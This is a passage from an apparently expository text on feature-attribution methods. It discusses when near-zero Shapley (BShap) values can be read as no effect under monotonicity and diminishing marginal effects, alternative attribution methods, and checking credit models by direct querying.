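A Shapley value close to zero is not, in general, evidence that a feature has no effect, because positive and negative effects can cancel. Bilodeau and colleagues criticise a study of clinical trials for treating such values as evidence that an eligibility rule had no effect. If the model is monotonic in a feature above its baseline, however, the terms in the feature's BShap attribution cannot have opposite signs. An attribution of exactly zero then means that moving the feature from its baseline to its explicand value does not change the model's output in any of the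 contexts BShap uses. If the model also has DME, raising the feature further does not change the output in those contexts either.

DME also limits how much one more unit of a feature can add to the output. BShap gives the explicand's own context a weight of 1/n, and the other contexts cannot contribute negative amounts, so the change in output in the explicand's context is at most n times the attribution. By concavity, one more unit adds at most n times the per-unit attribution. In the running example at (3, 1), the per-unit attribution of x₁ is 0.125, so another unit can add at most 0.25. It actually adds 0.05. The bound is loose, especially with many features, but an unrestricted model has no such bound.

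So restricting the models answers part of the objection, if the restriction holds. Designers can guarantee that it does, for example by using lattices or constraining a network's weights. Chen's ordinary network, the option-pricing networks and ChatGPT have no such guarantee, so the objection applies to them in full.

Other papers respond to the theorem by changing the attribution method. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) drops completeness as too restrictive and keeps only linearity. It defines attributions for simple functions that equal 1 inside a region and 0 outside, then combines them into attributions for the full model. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns scores for the internal parts of a language model and shows that these scores are neither complete nor linear, so the theorem does not apply to them. Only differences between the scores matter, and under the usual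 training the scores add up to zero. Unless all of them are zero, some must be negative even if no part ever lowers the output, which violates AIM.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. If the model's slope is bounded, enough random queries near the input being explained will detect a feature's influence as reliably as desired. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 queries detect it over 90% of the time without false alarms.

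Checking Chen's credit models takes far fewer queries because the three late-payment counts only run from 0 to 4. For one applicant, 125 model calls cover every combination of the counts, while calculating BShap for the applicant in Chen's example takes 256. The 125 calls show whether, at that applicant's income and debts, the model is monotonic in each count, whether its steps shrink or grow, and whether longer delays always add more risk than shorter ones. In the additive model, the other features only shift the score by a constant, so the results for the score apply to every applicant, though results for the probability do not necessarily.
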